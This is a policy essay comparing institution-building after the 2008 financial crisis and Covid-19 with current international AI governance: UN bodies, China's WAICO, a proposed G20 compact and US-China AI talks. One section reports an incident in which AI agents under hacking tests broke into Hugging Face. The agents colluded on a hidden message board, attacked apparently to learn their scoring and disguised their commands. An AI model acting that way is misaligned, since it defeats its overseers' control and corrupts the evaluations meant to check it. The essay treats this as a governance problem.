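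## Institutions built after the 2008 financial crisis and Covid-19

The nuclear hotline came ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, and governments tightened the Montreal Protocol after measurements from aircraft had linked the ozone hole to CFCs. Chesterman concludes from similar history that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". His examples include the League of Nations, founded after the First World War, and the United Nations, founded after the Second.

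His rule is too strong as worded. The World Trade Organization opened in 1995 after more than seven years of ordinary bargaining, without a disaster to speed it up. The IAEA, another of his examples, opened twelve years after Hiroshima, which was hardly a quick response to the bomb. A weaker claim, that governments build institutions much faster after a shock, matters more for AI. The 2008 financial crisis supports this claim, but the Covid-19 pandemic mostly doesn't.

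### Finance after Lehman Brothers

The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and banks in many countries soon stopped lending to one another. Two months later the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, met in Washington. At their next meeting, in London in April 2009, they created the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which looks for dangers to the financial system and coordinates the rules that its members apply at home.

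Leaders could create the Financial Stability Board (FSB) quickly because most of it already existed. Finance ministers and central bankers had been meeting as the G20 since 1999. Leaders turned the Financial Stability Forum, founded the same year, into the FSB by giving it a new name, a broader mandate and more members, including China. The FSB has a small staff in Basel and no legal power over anyone.

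The stricter rules came from the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors that had been writing standards since the 1970s. Its Basel III standards, published in December 2010, made banks hold more of their owners' money against losses. Supervisors measure this as

capital ratio = common equity ÷ risk-weighted assets,

where a risky loan counts for more than a safe government bond. The old minimum was 2%. Basel III raised it to 4.5% and added a buffer of 2.5%, which a bank can use only if it limits its dividends. A bank with $100 billion of weighted assets had needed $2 billion, so a loss of $3 billion would have wiped it out. With $7 billion, it survives that loss with $4 billion left. The largest banks must hold still more. Supervisors score how much damage each bank's failure would do, and a score above a set threshold automatically brings a surcharge and closer supervision, according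 to Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*. This is the "if-then" form of regulation that some people want for AI.

Congress took longer. The Dodd–Frank Act, which rewrote American financial regulation and created a consumer protection bureau, became law on 21 July 2010, 22 months after Lehman's collapse. The Senate passed the final bill 60 to 39, and only three Republicans in each chamber supported it. Even after the worst financial crisis since the 1930s, the bill had no votes to spare against a filibuster, so negotiators dropped a $19 billion charge on large financial firms to keep the support of Scott Brown, one of the three Republican senators.

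Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the speed of the response to shared losses, a cause that experts understood, existing institutions, and officials with emergency powers. It also helped that some plans already existed. The US Treasury had published a plan to reorganise financial regulation six months before Lehman failed, and Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed a consumer agency in 2007. Neither the FSB nor Basel III required a treaty, so officials could agree on them without the votes of 67 US senators.

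The losses were less evenly shared than this account suggests. The crisis began with American mortgages, and China's economy still grew by about 9% in 2009. But China's exports had collapsed, and the reforms gave it seats on both the FSB and the Basel Committee. Both countries therefore had a reason to cooperate, even though the United States was plainly more to blame. The crisis also hurt poorer countries outside the G20, but they had little say in the new rules.

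Some of the reforms did not last. In 2018 Congress, with votes from both parties, raised the asset threshold above which banks automatically faced stricter supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve partly blamed looser supervision in its own review. In 2025 the Trump administration told the consumer bureau's staff to stop most of their work. The international rules have also been delayed. Supervisors agreed on the last part of Basel III in 2017, but American regulators did not propose their version until 2023, and then promised to rewrite it after banks objected.

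The reforms came too late for the 2008 crisis but were in place when Covid shut down much of the world economy in March 2020. The largest banks held up, although enormous spending by governments and central banks helped them.

### The pandemic agreement

Official figures put deaths from Covid at more than 7 million, and Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates of 19.2 to 36.3 million excess deaths. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared an emergency on 30 January 2020. Its members decided to negotiate a pandemic agreement 22 months later, on 1 December 2021, when richer countries had already vaccinated most adults. They missed their first deadline, in May 2024, and adopted the agreement on 20 May 2025. The agreement, which WHO calls legally binding, does not bind any country yet. Countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens, and 60 of them must then ratify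 it before it takes effect.

The annex is meant to set the terms of a trade. A country that finds a dangerous new virus would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, participating manufacturers would give WHO access to 20% of the vaccines, tests and treatments they make during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. According to Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*, richer countries want fast and sometimes anonymous sharing, and have resisted making every user of the data sign an enforceable contract. Poorer countries fear that without contracts they would hand over the data and get nothing in return.

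They have good reason for this fear. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples in 2007 because companies were using them to develop vaccines that it could not afford. WHO's members responded in 2011 with a separate agreement on influenza that uses contracts, so the idea is workable. African countries now propose going further. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) describes their "federated model", in which samples and data stay under the control of the country or region they came from. A manufacturer would need one contract with that country or region to access them and another with WHO to share the benefits.

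Negotiators missed the annex's first deadline in May 2026, even though WHO was dealing with a new Ebola outbreak. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries, reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush in September. When two more weeks of talks ended on 13 November, the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to APA's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as May 2027.

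The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, will not be part of the WHO pandemic agreement. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Donald Trump ordered the country to leave WHO and told officials to stop negotiating the agreement. The withdrawal took effect a year later.

| Step | Finance: months since Lehman's collapse | Pandemic: months since WHO declared an emergency |
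|---|---|---|
| Leaders meet, or members agree to negotiate | 2 | 22 |
| FSB created, or pandemic agreement adopted | 7 | 64 |
| Detailed rules agreed | 27 (Basel III) | 88, if members meet the new deadline |
| Those rules begin to apply | 52 | Unknown; 60 countries must ratify |

### Why the larger shock produced less

The comparison in the table slightly favors finance, because creating a forum is easier than writing a treaty for nearly 200 countries. WHO's members were also quicker when they avoided a treaty. Governments set up a Pandemic Fund at the World Bank in September 2022, 32 months after the emergency began. In June 2024 WHO's members amended the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting outbreaks. The amendments took effect 15 months later for every country that had not rejected them, though the United States had. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore go slightly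 too far when they conclude that Covid produced little or no lasting international architecture. The fund and the amendments followed the same pandemic as the delayed agreement, which suggests that the legal form and an existing host institution mattered more than the size of the disaster.

The two crises also gave governments different incentives. A country could not protect itself from a banking panic by closing its borders, and its own banks were safer when foreign banks held more capital. In a pandemic, governments could close their borders and buy vaccines for their own people first, and sending doses abroad left fewer at home. Once the vaccines worked, richer countries had less need for a pandemic agreement, just as negotiations were starting.

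Politics made this worse. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that governments argued about where the virus came from, people stopped trusting experts, and WHO had no enforcement power. The United States and China blamed each other for the pandemic, whereas in 2008 they needed each other to end a recession. Two crises are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

AI has some of both kinds of problem. If criminals can use any country's models to attack banks everywhere, stronger safeguards abroad help everyone, just as better-capitalized banks abroad do. But a government that expects the best model to give it a decisive advantage may keep that model to itself, as it might a scarce vaccine.

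### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing for hacking ability had broken into Hugging Face. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* summarises what two METR researchers and a colleague from Redwood Research found in six days at OpenAI. More than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to share a message board, where they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scoring them. Some also disguised the commands they had run, on a small scale.

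Politicians reacted within days. FedScoop reports that Jay Obernolte cited the break-in that same week as a reason to give CAISI more money. Two days after the disclosure, Ted Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced their "kill switch" bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The White House said it was monitoring the incident. In September, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and accused OpenAI of continuing the tests after learning that agents were misbehaving. METR's review did not establish when the company knew.

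President Trump responded with a voluntary accord, which he and six AI companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document in which the companies promised internal controls, a team to check them and outside audits. Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its report is due in 120 days, in February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that its charter includes considering whether companies should be legally required to tell the government about hacking and security breaches. The Force is temporary, but the administration could extend its work or transfer it elsewhere.

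The break-in exposed a gap in the law. The final text of the administration's framework for testing models contained no process for public incident reporting, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), and the state laws don't clearly cover what happened. LawAI, a legal research institute, analysed a definition of a reportable incident that matches the one in California's SB 53. Three of the definition's four categories do not apply to the Hugging Face break-in. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the break-in probably doesn't meet every part of that test. A company could therefore lose control of hundreds of agents and have no clear duty to report it.

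There are proposals for a better system. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposed an incident regime based on those in aviation, nuclear power and risky biological research. Companies would decide in advance which events count as incidents, and an incident would trigger a rapid response phase. In September Senator Edward Markey proposed a five-member board that could demand evidence and would have to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. A bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board followed in November, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*. A board with the power to demand evidence would have been useful in July, when METR could examine the incident only because OpenAI let it. The United States had a weaker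 version, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Biden administration set up in 2022. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025.

By early December the break-in had produced an accord, a temporary task force, several bills and a House caucus on AI safety. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that seven of the caucus's 26 founding members are Republicans. None of these is a lasting body that can inspect a company. The European Commission could demand documents because it had created its AI Office more than two years before the break-in. But it is too early to call the American response a failure. Less than five months had passed, and the FSB did not exist that soon after Lehman's collapse either. It was created in the seventh month. The seventh month after the Hugging Face break-in will be February 2027, when the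 task force is due to report.

There is still good reason to expect less this time. Nobody died, China lost nothing, and one company caused the damage, which fell mostly on Hugging Face. Nvidia is now buying Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents*. People also disagree about what the incident means. Klonick (2026) argues in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that talk of a rogue AI is self-serving hype that steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. The public interest groups that wrote to Congress blamed OpenAI's choices about the agents' objectives and safeguards. Their diagnosis seems compatible with taking the danger seriously, since a bank run also results from people's earlier choices.

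Several smaller shocks might lead to regulation where one would not. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, told Fortune (2026) that the break-in might not lead to regulation by itself, but that American regulators had now had several "wake-up moments", including Anthropic's Mythos. A shock also doesn't have to be an accident. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse cites sources who said that a bipartisan Senate bill under negotiation in September owed more to an Anthropic researcher's resignation than to the break-in.

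Governments can respond faster when the means to act are already in place, as an earlier scandal shows. When people used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexual images of real people, authorities in Brazil, the EU and California made separate demands. xAI blocked the images only where they were illegal, according to Just Security. In July 2026, the EU went further and banned AI systems that make such images. It could act quickly because it was already amending the AI Act.

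### Waiting for a larger shock

Relying on a crisis is dangerous because the one that persuades governments to act may be one they can't recover from. They can rescue banks, and economies can grow again, but nobody could recall a stolen model from thousands of computers, and an engineered virus might spread faster than any vaccine. In July 2026, three months before Chesterman stated his rule about crises, *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (Chesterman and Hall, 2026) called for an international AI agency now. The two positions are consistent, but together they are bleak, because they imply that governments need to build an institution before a crisis, which they have rarely done.

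An example with invented numbers illustrates the risk of waiting for a disaster before building an institution. Suppose that each year there is a 20% chance of an AI disaster that would prompt governments to act and that they could recover from, and a 5% chance of one they could not recover from. The recoverable disaster would come first 80% of the time. Ministers would then need no persuading, so the hypothetical testing office would open in 30 months instead of 42, with an 88% chance of avoiding an unrecoverable disaster in that time. If the office prevents unrecoverable disasters once it opens, waiting works about 70% of the time, while starting today and taking the full 42 months works 84% of the time. If the two kinds of disaster were equally likely, at 5% a year each, waiting would work only 44% of the time.

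If Chesterman is right, however, governments may refuse to start today, and the next best choice is to prepare. With a draft law and provisional staff ready, the office might open 12 months after the first disaster, which would raise the 70% to 76%. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend similar preparation for international agreements. They want governments to draft treaties in advance, agree on "red lines", and give testing bodies emergency powers that take effect under set conditions. They cite the 2016 amendment on HFCs, which was fully drafted years before governments were willing to adopt it.

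A plan drafted before a crisis may still not be adopted after one. The Baruch Plan was ready in 1946, but no later shock persuaded Stalin to accept it. Officials who hold emergency powers after a disaster may also use them on whatever frightened people most, which may not be the main danger.

Governments could also learn more from incidents that hurt nobody. Markey's bill would let people report near misses anonymously, as American aviation has done since 1976. In autumn 1974, a United Airlines crew misread an approach to Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

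## The UN panel, the AI summits and China's proposed organisation

United's warning never reached the TWA crew because nobody then collected such reports for all airlines. Most governments are in a similar position to that crew on AI, because the frontier developers and the best-funded testing bodies are in a handful of countries. In 2024 a UN advisory body looked at the seven most important international initiatives on AI governance. Only the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, had joined all of them, and about a hundred countries had joined none, according to Chesterman, who was the body's principal researcher. The UN has since set up a scientific panel and a forum for all its members, and China has started an organisation of its own.

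### The panel

On 22 September 2024 UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text in which they promised to create both bodies. Chesterman recalls "no appetite and even less money" for anything more ambitious. The dates in the table come from the international law professor Magliveras (2026) and from the web page for the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

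| Step | Date | Months since the Compact |
|---|---|---|
| UN members adopt the Compact | 22 September 2024 | 0 |
| General Assembly sets the terms for both bodies | 26 August 2025 | 11 |
| Panel publishes its preliminary report | 1 July 2026 | 21 |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance first meets, in Geneva | 6–7 July 2026 | 21 |
| Second Dialogue due in New York | May 2027 | 32 |

The decision lag was 11 months and the building lag another 10, for a total of 21. The IAEA took 44 months, but a panel that reviews existing research is much easier to build than an inspectorate. The panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, over American objections, and they had less than five months to write the report.

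Their central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities. They also warn that by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act, a problem the International AI Safety Report calls the "evidence dilemma". Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes one of the two co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He says that evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI is growing, and that science cannot guarantee that more capable systems will not cause catastrophic harm.

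Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so the agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than if unconnected groups had written them. The UN report's advantage is political. A government that was not invited to Bletchley may distrust a report that began there, but it can hardly raise that objection to a panel that its own diplomats helped create.

The panel also found that computing power, data and engineers are concentrated in "a handful of firms in a handful of countries". It warned that a country that relies on foreign models may lose practical control over their safeguards. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, objects to the proposed remedy, a Global AI Fund that the UN would help to organise. If the large technology companies supply the fund's computing power and training, poorer countries could depend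 on them even more. That risk depends on the fund's terms, because buying chips for a country to own would create less dependence than handing out credits for a company's cloud service.

Neither UN body can compel anyone to act. The panel has a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate" and is meant to inform policy without prescribing it, though proposing a fund comes close to prescription. It has no right to test models or demand companies' data. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion. Magliveras concludes that the UN's current efforts on AI cannot lead to binding law. McNeil goes further and calls the UN incapable of binding resolutions that would redistribute control over AI. The Security Council can legally bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

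The panel's lack of access can lengthen the recognition lag, because it reviews other people's research and learns of a change only after somebody publishes it. METR's finding about faster progress at Anthropic, for example, relied largely on data the company had not published. The panel plans short briefs on fast-moving issues, which would help, but its next annual report is not due until the Dialogue of May 2027.

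### Two days in Geneva

Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to IT-Online, governments were the only group that put capacity-building (helping countries acquire and use AI) first. Most other groups put safety first. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

The Geneva meeting produced no treaty and no plan to negotiate one. The General Assembly's resolution called for a summary from the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, so governments had no text to sign. Rein Tammsaar, the Estonian co-chair, had hoped the meeting would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the 1945 conference that wrote the UN Charter. But the delegates in San Francisco had two months and started from a draft the great powers had already negotiated. Seven weeks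 after the Geneva meeting, Magliveras found no discussion at the UN of an AI treaty.

The Dialogue has little to decide for now, but it gave every government an equal seat, and regular meetings may be useful if someone later brings a serious proposal. The WHO's members could amend their rules on outbreaks fairly quickly after Covid because they already had a body in which to do it.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

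The governments' preference for capacity-building also helps explain why the emphasis of the AI summits changed. Britain called the first one, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the AI Safety Summit. The United States and China both endorsed its declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and also praised AI's "enormous global opportunities". Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds this pairing of danger and promise in international documents from the UN to military summits. The pairing let later hosts change the emphasis without contradicting anything governments had already signed.

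At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and ten countries and the EU agreed that their testing bodies would work together. Chesterman reports that many who attended the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 thought it was more a trade show for promoting AI than a forum for managing it. The United States and Britain declined to sign its final statement. India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in Delhi in February 2026 and emphasised how countries could share AI's benefits.

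The summits began to pay more attention to development before Donald Trump, who rejects global rules on AI, returned to office three weeks ahead of the Paris summit. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored international AI bodies and agreements on what they emphasise, and found more attention to development at Seoul than at Bletchley. A more likely cause than Trump's return is that most governments have no frontier developer at home. They can do little about how a company in California trains its models, but they can ask for chips, skills training and cheap access to AI. Host governments also wanted investment for their own industries.

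The summits may be returning to safety. Chesterman sees signs that by mid-2026 Anthropic's Mythos model, which is skilled at finding security flaws, was changing governments' calculations. A country whose banks can be attacked with a foreign model has a reason to care about that model's safeguards, whatever it thinks about development.

### The testing network

The summits' most useful result is probably a network of national testing bodies. Several governments set up AI safety institutes after Bletchley, and officials launched the international network in San Francisco in November 2024, a year after that first summit. Its members can compare methods and run the same tests on the same model. Any treaty with a danger threshold would depend on this kind of work.

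The network has no power over developers, and China is not a member. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which it calls its counterpart to the institutes (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). If Chinese evaluators never run the network's tests, the Chinese government has little reason to accept the results. Governments could fix this by jointly testing an open-weight model, which anyone can download, so neither side would have to reveal secrets.

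In December 2025 the network removed "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British and American offices had already dropped the word. The change is a small loss if it keeps the Trump administration's evaluators in the network, and "measurement" describes the work better anyway.

### China's organisation

Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the ceremony, although WAICO is outside the UN system.

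The agreement takes effect once three countries have ratified it. China's legislature did so on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), and the Russian government accepted it the same month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as both the date of the Russian decree accepting the agreement and the date the agreement takes effect. It is more likely to be the date of the decree, because no third ratification appears to have followed by early December. WAICO therefore probably does not yet exist in law, although it has a charter and a host city.

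By 12 August the number of founding countries had grown to 38. They include Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Kenya and Serbia. In Anna Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The Intellectual Majority"), a Russian adviser on the BRICS group of emerging economies points out that no G7 or EU country has joined. Seven of the eleven BRICS members have joined, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not. India wants to speak for developing countries itself. Singapore was still considering its invitation in September, and Bangladesh chose to be an observer.

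WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its agreed tasks are to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, train people, share open-source software and align national rules and technical standards. It has a council of all its members and a secretariat, but no inspectors or standing scientific body. Members settle disputes by consultation. China has also offered practical help, including 5,000 training places for developing countries and a weather-warning system for 30 of them. Sytnik argues that this practical help is the reason to have WAICO as well as the UN, which can give 193 countries a place to agree on principles but does not provide chips or cloud computing.

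Each country has one vote. The council needs two-thirds of its members present, and if they cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of those voting can decide. With 38 members, a decision would need at least 26 present and 18 in favour, but with three members, two would be enough. If a third country ratified soon and the rest ratified much later, China and Russia could make the early decisions on their own, perhaps including the rules of procedure and the first budget. Members could prevent this by agreeing to postpone important decisions until, say, twenty of them had ratified.

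The organisation's funding could matter more than its voting rules. Countries will pay yearly contributions on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, and the council can also accept money from companies and individuals. Sytnik notes that the agreement sets no limit on one donor's share and does not require a public register of donations. A secretariat in Shanghai that relied on money from China and Chinese companies would have trouble contradicting them, even if every country had an equal vote.

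WAICO went from proposal to signature quickly because its members take on so few obligations. They pay a yearly fee and may receive some training. By contrast, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a binding convention on AI that requires governments to protect people's rights. It opened for signature in September 2024, and according to Magliveras, no country had ratified it by August 2026.

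### How the bodies compare

Guey and colleagues finished their study in June 2026, a month before the signing. They coded 15 international agreements and institutions on three features: who may join, how much formal machinery they have, and what they are for. To measure purpose, they gave each body 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of seven themes, then used five of those scores to work out

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

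A high score means a body stresses national sovereignty and wider access to AI, and a low score means it stresses rights and safety. Breadth runs from 0 for a small club to 1 for a body open to all. A body gets one formalisation point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. These are ten of the fifteen.

| Body or agreement | Who may join | Orientation | Breadth | Formalisation |
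|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO (as proposed) | Any country | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| BRICS statement on AI | Club | +2.0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative (2023) | Any country | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Any country | +1.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Any country | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Bletchley summit | Club | −1.0 | 0.60 | 2 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Countries with shared values | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
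| Global Partnership on AI | Countries with shared values | −1.0 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Council of Europe convention | Countries with shared values | −1.5 | 0.40 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Region | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

The study concludes that WAICO is designed to do what no other organisation does, which is to admit every country regardless of its values and focus mainly on development. The only similar effort it finds is China's own 2023 initiative, which was a declaration rather than an organisation.

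The pattern is believable, but the gap is less clear than it looks. Three themes raise the score and two lower it, so it can run from −2 to +3, and a body that gave full weight to all five would score +1. UNESCO's recommendation, which is open to everyone, scores +1. WAICO is therefore alone in its corner only if the line is drawn between +1 and +1.5. The scores also rest on the researchers' own judgment, which they have not yet checked with a formal reliability test. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

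The formalisation score has changed most since June. The signed agreement is a public charter that lists the founders, sets voting rules, and provides for a secretariat and a budget. Under the study's rule, WAICO might now score 5 instead of 1, level with the EU AI Act. WAICO has not yet hired anyone, so the scale evidently measures what is written down rather than what a body can do.

Guey and colleagues made three testable predictions about WAICO. They expected it to attract mainly developing countries and to impose no political conditions on members. Both predictions have held so far, although the council must approve new applicants. They also expected little overlap in membership with the Global Partnership on AI, which mostly advanced economies founded in 2020. The overlap is small, but Brazil and Serbia belong to both. Their best description of WAICO is "a caucus with an address", where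 developing countries could agree on a position before taking it to the UN.

### A British plan for the G20

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

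The G20 is a sensible choice because the United States, China, India and the EU all belong to it, while WAICO, the G7 and the testing network each lack at least one of them. The G20 also set up the Financial Stability Board within seven months of Lehman's collapse, but its leaders were then facing a shared recession. It works by consensus, so a single government can weaken the text or block it.

A compact needs a lasting mechanism to be more than a statement. Incident reporting looks like the easiest one to start with. The EU and California already require companies to report serious incidents, so the G20 could agree on a common form and ask an existing body to collect the reports. Independent checks would be harder, because somebody would have to persuade companies to give access to evaluators, perhaps foreign ones. G20 leaders usually meet late in the year, so a compact adopted at their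 2027 meeting would probably come only weeks before the end of that year, the deadline implied by the AI Futures Project's forecast.

### Many bodies or one?

Political scientists call an arrangement like this a regime complex, in which several international bodies deal with the same issue and none is in charge of the others. One inventory cited by Guey and colleagues lists more than a hundred institutions that deal with AI. Natorski cites another study that counted 47 proposals for new institutions.

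The legal scholar Matthijs Maas sees advantages in having overlapping bodies. As Chesterman explains in a review of Maas's book *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, they can try different approaches and learn from one another, and they suit a world whose governments disagree. Small groups of like-minded countries can agree on a norm first and let others adopt it later. A mistake by one body would also do less harm, whereas a single world agency with a bad mandate might keep it for decades.

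Chesterman thinks this is too optimistic, because companies can move to whichever country has the most permissive rules, and others may not have time to wait for norms to spread from small groups. Chesterman's main complaint is that the book, which uses the word "we" more than 400 times, does not explain why the governments and companies with the power to build a better system would want to.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether a country or company can escape a strict body by choosing a lax one. At the moment it mostly can't, because the international bodies impose almost no requirements. The strict rules are in national and European law, and joining WAICO does not exempt a Chinese company from the AI Act when it sells a model in Europe. A company can still move its research to a country with weaker laws, but it could do that however many international bodies there were. The danger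 would grow if governments signed a binding treaty, because a country that disliked the treaty's inspections could point to a more lenient set of standards and claim it already met them.

The case for experiment is also weaker than it could be, because learning from experiments requires trying different things and comparing the results, and most of these bodies hold meetings and publish texts. The best example of learning so far is probably the scientific assessment of AI, which began at Bletchley in November 2023 and reached the UN 32 months later, with the same scientist in a leading role. Human rights law is a less encouraging precedent. Chesterman notes that it also began with commitments that many countries accepted because little was required of them. The UN adopted its Universal Declaration in 1948, but the two main treaties based on it did not come into force until 1976.

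Having many bodies helps only if they can succeed separately. Suppose five of them each have a 20% chance of setting up working inspections of frontier developers by 2028. If those chances are independent, there is a 67% chance that at least one will succeed. But if all five need the consent of the same two governments, and there is a 20% chance of getting it, the chance that any of them succeeds is at most 20%, however many bodies there are. Inspections of American and Chinese companies are closer to this second case. A network that compares tests can do useful work without everyone's consent, so having a variety of bodies helps there.

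Rival powers could also stop countries from belonging to several bodies at once. In June 2026 Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI and its supply chains, and then became a founder of WAICO. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries joining the Chinese system could lose their place in the American one. If it carries out that threat, fewer governments will be able to take what they learn in one group to the other. Kenya is unusual in being both a founder of WAICO and a member of the testing network. If its officials can get one of the network's tests into WAICO's technical standards, that will be a good example of the learning Maas hopes for.

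## What the United States and China have agreed on AI

Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so international inspections would need the consent of both governments. Since November 2023 the two have agreed to hold talks on AI, to warn each other about serious AI incidents and to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The American government also reports a broader understanding about military AI, but neither government included it in its written account of the meeting.

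### Two meetings under Biden

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their officials would discuss the risks of AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The White House called the meeting candid and constructive, and said the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. Chinese officials said they had objected sternly to American restrictions on China's AI industry and wanted the UN to be the main channel for global rules. The meeting produced no joint statement, and no second round followed. But each government co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI in 2024.

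On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This time both governments published the same point. The promise required little of them, because neither was known to want a machine making that decision, and neither can inspect the other's command system to check. It also doesn't cover the software that detects an attack or recommends a response, so a president with ten minutes to decide and only a mistaken computer warning to go on would still count as being in control.

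Biden left office two months later. Little further cooperation followed until Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to The Standard.

### From Beijing to Washington

During that visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". This was a current concern because Anthropic had recently held back its Mythos model, which hackers could exploit. Five days later China's foreign ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Its spokesman described the aim more loosely, as making AI serve "the progress of human civilisation".

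The governments' accounts of the whole summit differed in a similar way. In *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu finds that Washington advertised deals and Beijing a doctrine. Both used the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. Specialists also disagreed about how much the summit had achieved. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called it "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai argued that the meeting had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks.

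The first talks took place in New York on 20 September, four months after the presidents agreed to them. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side and Bessent the American one. The official Chinese report, which China Daily carried as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is almost entirely about trade and mentions AI in only one sentence. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism. Bessent said they had agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline, and hoped to reach a common view of the main risks, such as AI agents that escape control, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026).

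Xi then visited Washington, and on 26 September both governments announced the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* finds the two governments' wording similar except for the dialogue's name. China's foreign ministry called it the "China-US AI Dialogue", while the White House called it the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the leaders had agreed to use that term. Trump prefers it because he thinks "artificial" sounds fake.

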